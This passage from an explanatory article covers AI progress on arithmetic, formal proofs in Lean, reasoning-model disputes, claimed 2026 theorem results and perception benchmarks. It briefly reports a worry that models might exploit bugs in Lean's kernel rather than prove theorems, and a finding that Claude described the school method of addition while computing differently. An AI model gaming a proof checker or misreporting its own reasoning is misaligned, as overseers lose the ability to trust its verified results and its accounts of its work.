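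These results support a weaker version of the paradox, in which most tasks are either hard for both people and machines or easy for both, but a few that people find easy remain hard for machines. Narayanan's objection still applies, since each benchmark covers only one kind of task, and designers have little reason to include tasks that every model can already do. A benchmark can also consist almost entirely of tasks that only people find easy. On the visual tasks in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), people averaged 96.1% and the best model scored 10.6%, but this doesn't show how common such tasks are.

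### Closed problems and automatic checks

Narayanan thinks it matters more whether a problem is closed or open. Chess is closed because its rules are completely specified and every relevant fact is on the board, while law is open because almost anything about the world may matter to a case. He argues that the early reasoning programs worked only in closed and very narrow domains. STRIPS, a planning program from the 1970s that Moravec praised, could work out how to stack blocks, but programs of this kind quickly went wrong on real problems. The other successes Moravec had in mind were in theorem proving, calculus and checkers, which are also closed.

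Researchers had complained about this long before. Newell recalled that by the mid-1960s, AI programs could do single, well-defined tasks that people find hard, but not the many supposedly trivial tasks that require common sense.

Narayanan also questions the evolutionary explanation. He accepts that reasoning is recent, but suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities beneath it. Moravec similarly said that reasoning depends on older knowledge. They reach opposite conclusions because Moravec was thinking of closed problems when he called reasoning easy, while Narayanan is thinking of open ones when he calls it hard.

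Narayanan also proposes that machines are limited by a lack of verifiers, the quick and accurate checks that verifiable rewards depend on. A chess program can play millions of games against itself and learn from who won. An AI system could write millions of legal arguments, but it would have no immediate way to tell which ones were good. In medicine, reasoning may be limited by existing knowledge, so even a cleverer machine would have to wait for clinical trial results. These limits also apply to people, and they don't depend on how old a skill is.

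He warns against using the paradox to predict that a task will stay hard. Object recognition was a favourite example of something machines couldn't do until their performance rose dramatically around 2012. The main ideas behind that advance existed in the 1980s, but nobody had yet run them on graphics processors, which made the necessary computation practical. This history counts against treating the paradox as a permanent law, but it counts less against Moravec, who expected faster computers to make machines good at perception eventually.

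Narayanan's prediction has had mixed results. In January 2026 he doubted that AI reasoning would become superhuman, but by October machines had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. His idea about verifiers helps explain why this happened in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof line by line.

Treated as a rule for forecasting, which is more than Narayanan wants from it, the idea about verifiers agrees with Erdil's evolutionary account in some cases and conflicts with it in others:

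| Task | If the age of the skill decides | If automatic checking decides |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Early, because the skill is new | Early, because a program can check proofs |
| Repairing pipes | Late, because it needs old skills of hand and eye | Late, because each attempt takes time and needs inspection |
| Walking in a computer simulation | Late, because walking is old | Early, because the simulator registers every fall |
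| Running a company | Early, because the skill is new | Late, because results take years and have many causes |

The success of Erdil's forecast about mathematics and plumbing therefore doesn't favour evolution over automatic checking, since both explanations imply the same order. Running a company is a better test. Erdil expected AI to raise managers' productivity substantially, though he thought that a shortage of data would slow progress and that people would keep the jobs for legal and social reasons. Legal argument is about as recent as mathematics, but no program can reliably tell a good argument from a bad one, so law may be a clearer test.

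## Mathematics and formal reasoning: from failed sums to new theorems

In 2020 the best language model could write a plausible news story but couldn't reliably add two four-digit numbers. Language models have since helped mathematicians prove new theorems. Most of the early failures had narrow causes that engineers worked around one at a time, though many people had taken them as a sign that networks can imitate intuition but not reason.

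In 2020, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, but only 80% of three-digit ones, about a quarter of four-digit ones and 9% of five-digit ones, according to the paper that introduced it. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model hadn't simply memorized the answers. Many of its wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1.

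GPT-3 got sums wrong even though the chips it ran on did arithmetic extremely fast and without mistakes. It couldn't use the chips to calculate a sum directly, so it had to predict the answer as text, using whatever method it had learned in training.

### Why sums went wrong

Part of the trouble was in the tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read long numbers in pieces of up to three digits, counted from the left. For 6241875 + 5130462 = 11372337, the pieces are

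$$624\,|\,187\,|\,5 \;+\; 513\,|\,046\,|\,2 \;=\; 113\,|\,723\,|\,37$$

The last piece of each input has one digit and the last piece of the answer has two, so the columns don't line up. In 2024 Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse added commas to the numbers so that the pieces lined up from the right, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on long additions rose by about 20 percentage points. Most of its earlier mistakes were on sums like this one, where the answer is one digit longer than the inputs.

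Models also had too few steps to work out the answer. A pupil adds from the right and writes down each carry, but a language model has to write the leftmost digit first, and that digit can depend on the rightmost column. For example, 4,445 + 5,554 is 9,999, while 4,446 + 5,554 is 10,000. GPT-3 had to work out the first digit within its 96 layers, however long the numbers were.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal later proved that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems that many processors working in parallel could solve in a fixed number of rounds. If it can first write out enough intermediate steps, it can solve any problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. These theorems are about what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights, which training may not find.

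Errors also compound, which is why a network that gets 99% of its steps right would usually fail to multiply two ten-digit numbers. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $n$ steps succeed is $p^n$, which falls to one half at

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. With the same chance of success, it could complete 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy and 6,931 at 99.99%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets a model carry out a calculation about ten times as long.

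Models make more errors on unfamiliar problems, so their errors aren't independent. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. When they trained GPT-3 heavily on multiplication, it became almost perfect at the sizes in its training data but failed almost completely at larger ones. They concluded that it was matching pieces of calculations from its training rather than learning a general procedure.

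Language models' errors in logic looked more human. People often accept the invalid argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" because they believe its conclusion. In 2022 Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind found the same bias in language models, which judged arguments more accurately when the logic agreed with common knowledge. The models may have learned the bias from their training text, which is full of arguments by people who have it.

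### What a network does when it adds

Researchers have since opened up networks that can add and looked at how they do it. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on clock arithmetic with 113 hours. They found that it turned each number into positions on circles and added the angles using a rule from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi$$

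In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three ordinary language models do something similar. The models represent a number as a point on a kind of helix, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle of ten, each unit is a turn of 36°. In 36 + 59, the 6 lies at 216° and the 9 adds a turn of 324°. The total, 540°, is the same position as 180°, which stands for 5, the last digit of the answer.

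*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, describes a messier mechanism. The team traced arithmetic in several models to a sparse set of neurons, each of which follows a simple rule of thumb. One might respond when the answer lies between 150 and 180, and another when an input is even. No single neuron does the sum, but their combined output scores the right answer above any other. The two descriptions may be compatible, since a neuron that responds to a position on a circle would behave as if it followed a rule about even numbers or last digits.

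In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model worked along two paths at once. One path estimated the total at around 92, and the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Only 95 fits both results. The researchers found that the model used the same "6 plus 9" component to predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number, so the component wasn't a memorized answer to one sum.

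When researchers asked the model how it had added two numbers to get 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, separately from learning to add. A model's written reasoning may therefore not be an accurate record of its processing.

People don't rely only on the school method of addition either. In 1984 Lester Krueger and Elizabeth Hallford showed that people reject a false sum faster when it breaks the odd-even rule, as 2 + 2 = 5 does. Other experiments found that people reject wildly wrong answers faster than near misses. So people also seem to use rough size and simple number patterns, at least when checking sums, though nobody has shown that they do it with circles, as the machines do.

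### Writing the steps down

The easiest way to improve models' results was to have them write out their working. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, on grade-school word problems, with a few example problems before each question. PaLM got 18% right when the examples showed only the answers and 57% when they also showed the working, with no further training. Writing out its own working gave the model more passes through its layers before it answered.

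Another Google team then had PaLM solve each problem 40 times and took the most common answer, which raised the score to 74%. This works even when a model is usually wrong, as long as its wrong answers vary. If 40% of the attempts reach the right answer and no single wrong answer accounts for more than 10%, the right answer is the most common by a wide margin.

Sampling and voting are simple forms of search that choose among a model's attempts without changing the model. Training with verifiable rewards, as DeepSeek did with R1, also changes the weights, so the model becomes more likely to produce a good attempt the first time. But DeepSeek's program checked only the final answer. A model can reach a correct number by faulty reasoning, and many problems in advanced mathematics require a proof rather than a number.

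### Proofs a computer can check

Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician can write a proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. Here is a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
example (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The first line states the theorem. The next two use the definition of "even" to write $a$ as $m + m$ and $b$ as $n + n$. The last line gives $m + n$ as half of the total and uses a built-in procedure, omega, to confirm the algebra. If any line didn't follow, Lean would reject the proof.

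People first did this slowly, by hand. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze publicly asked for help checking a difficult proof he wasn't entirely sure of. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that Johan Commelin, who took on the job, thought it might take a year or more and worried that others would be unimpressed because Scholze had already proved the result. The work gets easier over time because, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out, once someone has added a result to Lean's library, everyone else can build on it.

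For AI developers, Lean offers a reward that is very hard to earn with bad reasoning. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which the company announced in 2024, learned from it in a loop:

1. A language model translates problems from English into Lean. From about a million problems, it produced some 80 million formal statements.
2. A second network, the prover, reads what remains to be proved. It proposes several next steps and estimates how far away the end is.
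3. A search program tries the most promising steps. Lean rejects those that don't follow and returns the new goal for those that do.
4. The search continues until Lean reports that nothing remains to be proved, or until time runs out. The program also tries to disprove each statement, so it can learn even from a mistranslation that turned a true statement into a false one.
5. Training makes the steps of successful proofs more probable and improves the estimates of the distance left.
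6. The improved prover goes back to the problems it couldn't solve.

The network and the search depend on each other. If a proof takes eight steps, with 30 possible moves at each, a blind search faces about 656 billion sequences. If the prover always ranks the right move among its top three, only 6,561 remain. DeepSeek's method learned nothing from a problem when every attempt failed. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof got around this by generating many variants of each hard problem, some of them easier, and training on those first.

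Lean can have bugs. Its guarantee depends on a small program called the kernel, which checks every proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and that some people began to worry that a model might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. He had not seen a model do this without being told to try. Lean's developers responded by encouraging more independent checkers. There are now 36, and Breitner wrote one that comes with a proof of its own correctness.

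### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, a month before AI systems reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard, a team at Apple argued that reasoning models were less capable than they seemed. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models on puzzles that they could make steadily harder. The best known, the Tower of Hanoi, requires moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

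Moving $n$ disks means moving $n-1$ of them out of the way, moving the largest, and moving the $n-1$ back on top. The number of moves $M(n)$ therefore roughly doubles with each disk:

$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1$$

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 7 moves with three disks and 1,023 with ten. The models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy fell to zero by about ten. Carelessness alone did not seem to explain the failures. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. They also did no better when the researchers gave them the correct procedure.

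Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short paper that named Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. He argued that the models had hit limits on output length, and that some had written that they were cutting the list of moves short. When he asked for a program that prints the moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, they wrote one. He also noticed that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet models scored zero for failing to solve them. Lawsen later said that his paper had started as a joke and contained mistakes.

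The output limit explains less than he claimed. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, ten disks need about 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 that Apple allowed. Fifteen disks need more than 300,000, so no model could have listed that solution. The limit explains failures on the largest towers, but the collapse began with smaller ones.

Compounding errors explain the collapse better. This table gives the chance of a perfect solution if a model makes independent errors at a constant rate.

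| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | below 0.01% | 36% |

If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, adding three disks can take it from usually solving the puzzle to almost never solving it, even though it is no worse at any single move. This could also explain why knowing the procedure didn't help the models, since they could still slip in carrying it out. But such slips don't explain why one model made around 100 correct moves on a large tower, yet went wrong within about five on a solvable river crossing that needs only 11. Familiarity probably helped with the tower, because the Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks.

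In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a language model to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They gave the model the strategy and asked it for one move at a time, repeating each request until one answer led the others by a fixed number of votes. If 1% of replies are wrong, waiting for a three-vote lead cuts the error rate to about one in a million per move, assuming that errors are independent and that only one wrong answer competes with the right one.

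Apple's experiment therefore showed that models are weak at long, unchecked calculations, but it didn't show that they can't reason. It is even less informative about how models differ from people, because the team didn't test any people, and someone who had to dictate 1,023 moves without notes would probably make a mistake too.

### The record up to December 2026

Scores on school mathematics rose quickly once models wrote out their working. GPT-4 got 92% of the grade-school problems right in March 2023. Less than a year earlier, PaLM's score of 57% had been impressive.

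The next target was the Olympiad, whose six problems require original proofs and are worth seven points each. In 2024 AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. People had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 35 within the contestants' time limits, reading the problems and writing their proofs in English. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) stresses that these were general-purpose models, not systems built for mathematics.

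Olympiad problems have known solutions. In 2026 models began to settle questions that nobody had answered.

| Month | Problem | Outcome | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance conjecture | False | Nine mathematicians read the proof |
| July | Jacobian conjecture, three or more dimensions | False | A short direct calculation |
| September | Navier–Stokes problem | Solved | Lean |
| October | Exponential Time Hypothesis | False | Lean |
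| November | Riemann hypothesis | True | Lean, with several independent checkers |

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps made of polynomials, such as the one that sends $(x, y)$ to $(x + y^2,\, y)$. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space around each point. For this map the determinant is 1 everywhere, and the polynomial map that sends $(x, y)$ to $(x - y^2,\, y)$ undoes it. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is a nonzero constant, some polynomial map undoes the original. To refute it, you need one map with a nonzero constant determinant that sends two different points to the same place.

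Anthropic's model Fable helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that it is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force. The news came in a short social media post, "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx", which became the headline of an article that *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites.

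OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, was the first of the year's two results on the Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, reported that OpenAI had fully formulated its results in Lean. A rival project by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge held back one result because its check in Lean hadn't finished. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, OpenAI released hundreds more results at once in October, which mathematicians call "The Drop".

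The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Each clause names three conditions, such as "$x$ is true, or $y$ is false, or $z$ is true", and the solver has to find values for the variables that satisfy every clause at once. Trying all combinations of $n$ variables takes $2^n$ attempts. Better methods existed, but their running times still grew exponentially, and the hypothesis said that every method's would. OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose running time, as Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category*, gives it, grows roughly as

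$$\exp\!\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right)$$

The square root grows without limit, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of $n$, but it does so extremely slowly. The best earlier methods took about $1.307^n$ steps. If we ignore the constants hidden in both formulas, the new method is faster only above about a million variables. The result overturned a belief on which many other theorems depended, but it won't speed up software.

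### Who did what: the unit distance conjecture

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid does well. Points that are 1 step apart in one direction and 8 in the other are $\sqrt{65}$ apart, because $1^2 + 8^2 = 65$, and so are points 4 and 7 steps apart. A point deep inside a large grid therefore has 16 partners at this distance, compared with four at distance 1. If you shrink the grid until $\sqrt{65}$ becomes 1, they all count. By choosing better numbers than 65 for larger grids, Erdős obtained

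$$n^{\,1 + C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, for some constant $C$. The exponent sinks slowly towards 1 as $n$ grows. He conjectured that this would be true of every arrangement, and most experts agreed. The new proof gives arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above zero.

The model found the whole argument. OpenAI (2026) says it was testing a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős's problems and had not aimed it at this one. In its working, the model wrote that the best arrangements might come from very complicated algebraic numbers, and added, "Number fields deserve a closer look." A number field extends the ordinary fractions. The grid comes from the simplest suitable one, which adds the square root of −1. The model used an infinite sequence of larger fields, which provide many more differences of length one, and drew on known theorems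 to show that suitable fields exist.

People chose the set of problems, worked with another AI system to improve the write-up, and checked the result. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians also shortened the argument. The model had used many prime numbers, but Will Sawin saw that one was enough. The shorter version gives an explicit exponent of about $1 + 6.24 \times 10^{-38}$, which Sawin later raised to 1.014.

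Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, asked why people had missed it. Somebody would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect other number fields to help, and know enough about a distant part of mathematics to complete the argument. Few people met even two of these conditions. Bloom credits the model's success to superhuman patience and knowledge of a vast range of techniques. These distinguish it from human mathematicians but don't require an alien way of reasoning.

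The discovery probably wasn't a fluke of one model. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), researchers gave the problem to a team of agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. Over 15 rounds, the agents passed along partial results and failed attempts and arrived at the same central idea. However, the researchers already knew that the conjecture was false, and Bloom's second condition suggests that knowing this helps a great deal.

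### Who did what: the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough $s$ is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the hypothesis says, every point where the function equals zero has a real part of exactly one half. This amounts to a limit on how irregular the prime numbers can be. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$ and $\mathrm{Li}(x)$ is the standard estimate, then for some constant $C$ and all $x$ from 2 upwards,

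$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{Li}(x)| \le C\sqrt{x}\,\log x$$

Below a million, for example, the estimate is about 78,627 primes and the true number is 78,498.

Claude's first attempt at the Riemann hypothesis failed, but Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had produced a new partial result about the zeta function. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, worked to understand the result, and Claude and another employee wrote it in Lean. In *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, Howlett called the result significant progress on a related problem.

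Alpöge announced the full proof on November 20. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of the work. Alpöge credits himself with the initial idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and with guiding Claude to the right counterpart for the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. For example, Claude suggested repeating a certain construction about $\sqrt{X}$ times when studying the primes up to $X$, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

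Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* concluded that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. The evidence comes mainly from Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. Still, most of the results in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), while Alpöge and Claude worked together for months.

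Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean rather than a paper, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked the code within a day. They confirmed that Lean's library states the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiles, and that it proves exactly that statement. They then ran the proof through several independent checkers, including Breitner's. Williams points out that the proof could be wrong only if all of these programs had unnoticed bugs.

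People know the proof is right but don't yet know why it works. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly.

### Where mathematicians see limits

Several Millennium Prize problems were still open in late November 2026, according to a Yam News report. They included the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Lists of unsolved problems have been poor guides to what machines can't do. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

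Timothy Gowers, another of the nine who checked the unit distance proof, tried to describe the limit in a way that applies to both people and machines. He proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to find it. If the hints take $k$ bits to write down, and the expert then needs time $t$ to finish, the difficulty is roughly

$$2^k + t$$

because an expert without the hints could try all $2^k$ possible ones. Ten bits of hints mean about a thousand possibilities, and 30 bits mean about a billion. "Look for a counterexample" might cost a single bit, though it would be worth more to someone who, like Gowers, had never thought of trying.

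In May Gowers guessed that the unit distance proof needed few hints, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's famous 2010 proof on a related problem would have needed many more. He was relieved that the model had found a counterexample, since he could imagine a machine finding one by trying many things and getting lucky. But he didn't expect the relief to last, and bet that harder proofs would follow soon. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was one, and it can't be explained as a lucky counterexample. But Alpöge supplied some of what Gowers would call hints, and we don't know how many bits of information they contained.

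AI has other limits in the parts of mathematics that aren't problem-solving. Daniel Litt, also one of the nine, observed that many people in his field work on long research programmes, in which new theory matters more than a clever argument. In May he thought AI had barely affected this work. Gowers guessed that models would soon do well at building theories, framing definitions and asking good questions, but he treated these abilities as separate from problem-solving.

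Bloom judges a proof partly by what it teaches. He gave the unit distance result a "moderated yes" because it revealed an unexpected use for number theory but brought no new geometric tools. Nobody can yet judge the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by that standard. Lean can confirm that each step follows, but not whether an idea is worth using again, so a model can't use a proof checker to practise judging that.

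## Perception, common sense and physical skill: where machines stand

In the month when Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, models from several companies were still miscounting the coffee mugs in a picture. People use their eyes for several different things, so it would be too quick to call this simply a failure of perception. Someone who comes home to a wet umbrella in the hall recognizes the umbrella, works out that somebody else is in, and reaches past it to hang up a coat. Machines are best at recognizing objects, worse at working out what a scene implies, and worst at acting in it. Even their recognition is less like ours than it first seemed.

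### How perception came to look solved

In 2009 Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced ImageNet, a huge collection of photographs that people had labelled over the internet. An annual competition used 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories, to train programs that label pictures. A program could offer five labels for each new photograph and passed if one of them was right. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, that failed on 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

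AlexNet's main components were filters, small grids of weights that respond to a particular pattern. The program slides each filter across the picture and records how well every spot matches it. During training, filters in the first layer come to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into textures and parts of objects. The last layer gives each label $k$ a score $z_k$, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

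$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the only labels are "cat", "dog" and "fox", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Training then adjusts the weights as it does in a language model, with the correct label in place of the next token. Nobody specifies what a cat looks like or which features of the picture the network should use.

By 2015 a Microsoft system had cut the error rate for recognizing objects in photographs to 3.6%. Andrej Karpathy, then a student at Stanford, practised the task, tested himself on 1,500 photographs and was wrong on 5.1%. The categories included about 120 breeds of dog, which favoured a network that had trained on hundreds of photographs of each. Its lower error rate was therefore weak evidence that computers recognized objects in general at least as well as people.

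The networks also used different cues from people. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced the test of shape against texture that Jaini and colleagues later gave to image generators. One picture was the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People usually called it a cat, while a standard network called it an elephant. The team then retrained the network on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which preserved the shapes but made the textures useless for identifying objects. After that, the network chose shape over texture 81% of the time, up from 22%. This showed that it could learn to use shape, though training on ordinary photographs had mostly taught it to use texture.

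Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge showed in 2019 how little shape mattered on ImageNet. Their network examined each picture in squares 33 pixels wide and added up the evidence for each label, ignoring where the squares were. Rearranging the squares would therefore have made little difference. Given five guesses per picture, the network was right 87.6% of the time, which would have won the 2012 ImageNet competition.

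A network could therefore match people on the test without recognizing objects the way people do. Also in 2019, Andrei Barbu and colleagues photographed household objects from odd angles and in odd places, such as a chair lying on its side. The accuracy of leading networks fell by 40 to 45 percentage points on these photographs.

### Questions that should be too easy

The models of 2026 accept both text and pictures, and they recognize ordinary objects far more reliably than those networks did. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of them on 544 elementary prompts to find out what they still get wrong. The Google team started from AI blunders that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions that tested the same abilities. Reviewers kept a question only if it was simple and relatable, and if it would seem absurd for a leading model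 to fail it.

One picture shows a group of coffee mugs, and the model has to count the ones in front with no steam (four). Another shows a neon sign, and the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word (green, yellow, white, blue and blue). Each question belongs to a family of four, and the variants change the wording, the objects or the layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

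The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra, from OpenAI, did best, with 92.4%. This drop is mostly what multiplication would produce anyway. If a model gets each of four prompts right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right with probability

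$$0.97^4 \approx 0.89$$

So the lower figure shows how quickly rare mistakes add up for somebody who relies on a model all day, rather than a weakness that the single tries had hidden. The five models also scored 100% when one success among several tries was enough, which suggests that their failures were occasional mistakes rather than a complete lack of ability.

Of all the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual questions than with questions about text and symbols.

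The way the team chose its questions limits what these figures can tell us. A question qualified only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. That sounds like a demanding filter, but it allows 20 chances to slip. If all five models were right 97% of the time on some question, the chance of at least one error would be

$$1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 0.46$$

Nearly half of such questions would qualify. The filter lets in many questions that models usually get right, which helps to explain the high scores, and removes most of those that models almost never get wrong. In Narayanan's terms, the team removed many of the tasks that are easy for both people and machines. We can't use the exam to estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. We also can't conclude from the 73% that vision is their weakest ability, since that figure depends partly on which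 blunders people found funny enough to share. The finding about extra reasoning is more robust, because it comes from comparing the same models on the same questions with more and less reasoning.

Models score much lower when questions are filtered more strictly. For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 questions about pictures, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. They kept only questions that three people had independently answered correctly, then removed the ones that models had mastered. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the remaining questions, and no model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions.

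Su and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of three tries was right. If every question were equally hard and the tries were independent, a model could reach 65.6% by being right on only 30% of its tries. But none of these percentages estimates how well a model counts in daily life, because the team removed questions that were easy for models. The team also kept only questions that people answered correctly, so the benchmark can't measure how often people would make mistakes on questions of this kind.

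### What a scene implies

Recognizing the objects in a scene often isn't enough to understand it. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents a test of what people infer from a scene without much thought. Elorian, an AI company, built the test with Scale AI, which tests models and supplies training data. It has 522 questions, 288 about still images and 234 about short videos. The table gives four of Elorian's own examples. On each, GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer in all three tries.

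| Picture | Question | Correct answer | The models' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library shelves of law journals | Would two more white books fit? | Yes, in the gaps | No, there is too little space |
| Horses pulling ploughs | Are the chains bearing the load? | Yes, they are taut | No, they hang slack |
| A light aircraft in a hangar | Are the people visitors or crew? | Crew, because the access panels are open | Visitors |
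| A striped flag | Which way is the wind blowing? | Toward the camera | From right to left |

People answered 93.1% of the questions correctly. The best model in Elorian's table, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. Scale Labs has since listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4%, a lead well within the margin of error.

This is better evidence of a real gap than the scores on the other two tests, because the makers selected questions for agreement among people rather than for failure by models. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* that reviewers kept only 522 of the 3,466 tasks that annotators wrote. The reviewers rejected questions that depended only on sharp eyesight or specialist knowledge, and those whose answers people disputed. This inflates the human score, since people will do well on questions that people agree about, but it would be hard to explain a gap of nearly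 40 points that way.

The questions also can't be answered by guessing from the text. When Guo and colleagues removed the pictures and videos, GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6%.

Models have much less trouble with common sense when a scene is described in words. SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test with over 200 questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions. Nine people without special knowledge averaged 83.7%. The test's makers once reported that this score beat every model they had tested, including Claude Fable with 81.9%, but they have since crossed out that claim. Nine people are too few to measure human performance precisely, but the models are clearly close to it. In CogGym, models also resembled people less when judging videos than when reading text.

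The comparison suggests that the models have learned a good deal about gaps, chains and visitors but often can't apply it to a picture. The two benchmarks have different questions, though, so this isn't a clean test. A better test would describe the library shelf in words, including the gaps, and check whether the models predicted that the books would fit. If they did, their difficulty would be extracting the facts from the picture.

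To answer the same question, Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to errors of perception, such as misjudging size or which way something faced. Another 41% involved inferring something the picture didn't show, and only 5% were errors of logic. But the 41% includes cases where the model missed a decisive visual cue, which made up 21% of all failures. Counting those as perception raises its share to 74%. The split between perception and inference therefore depends partly on how errors are classified, but logic is a minor cause either way.

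### Why models misread pictures

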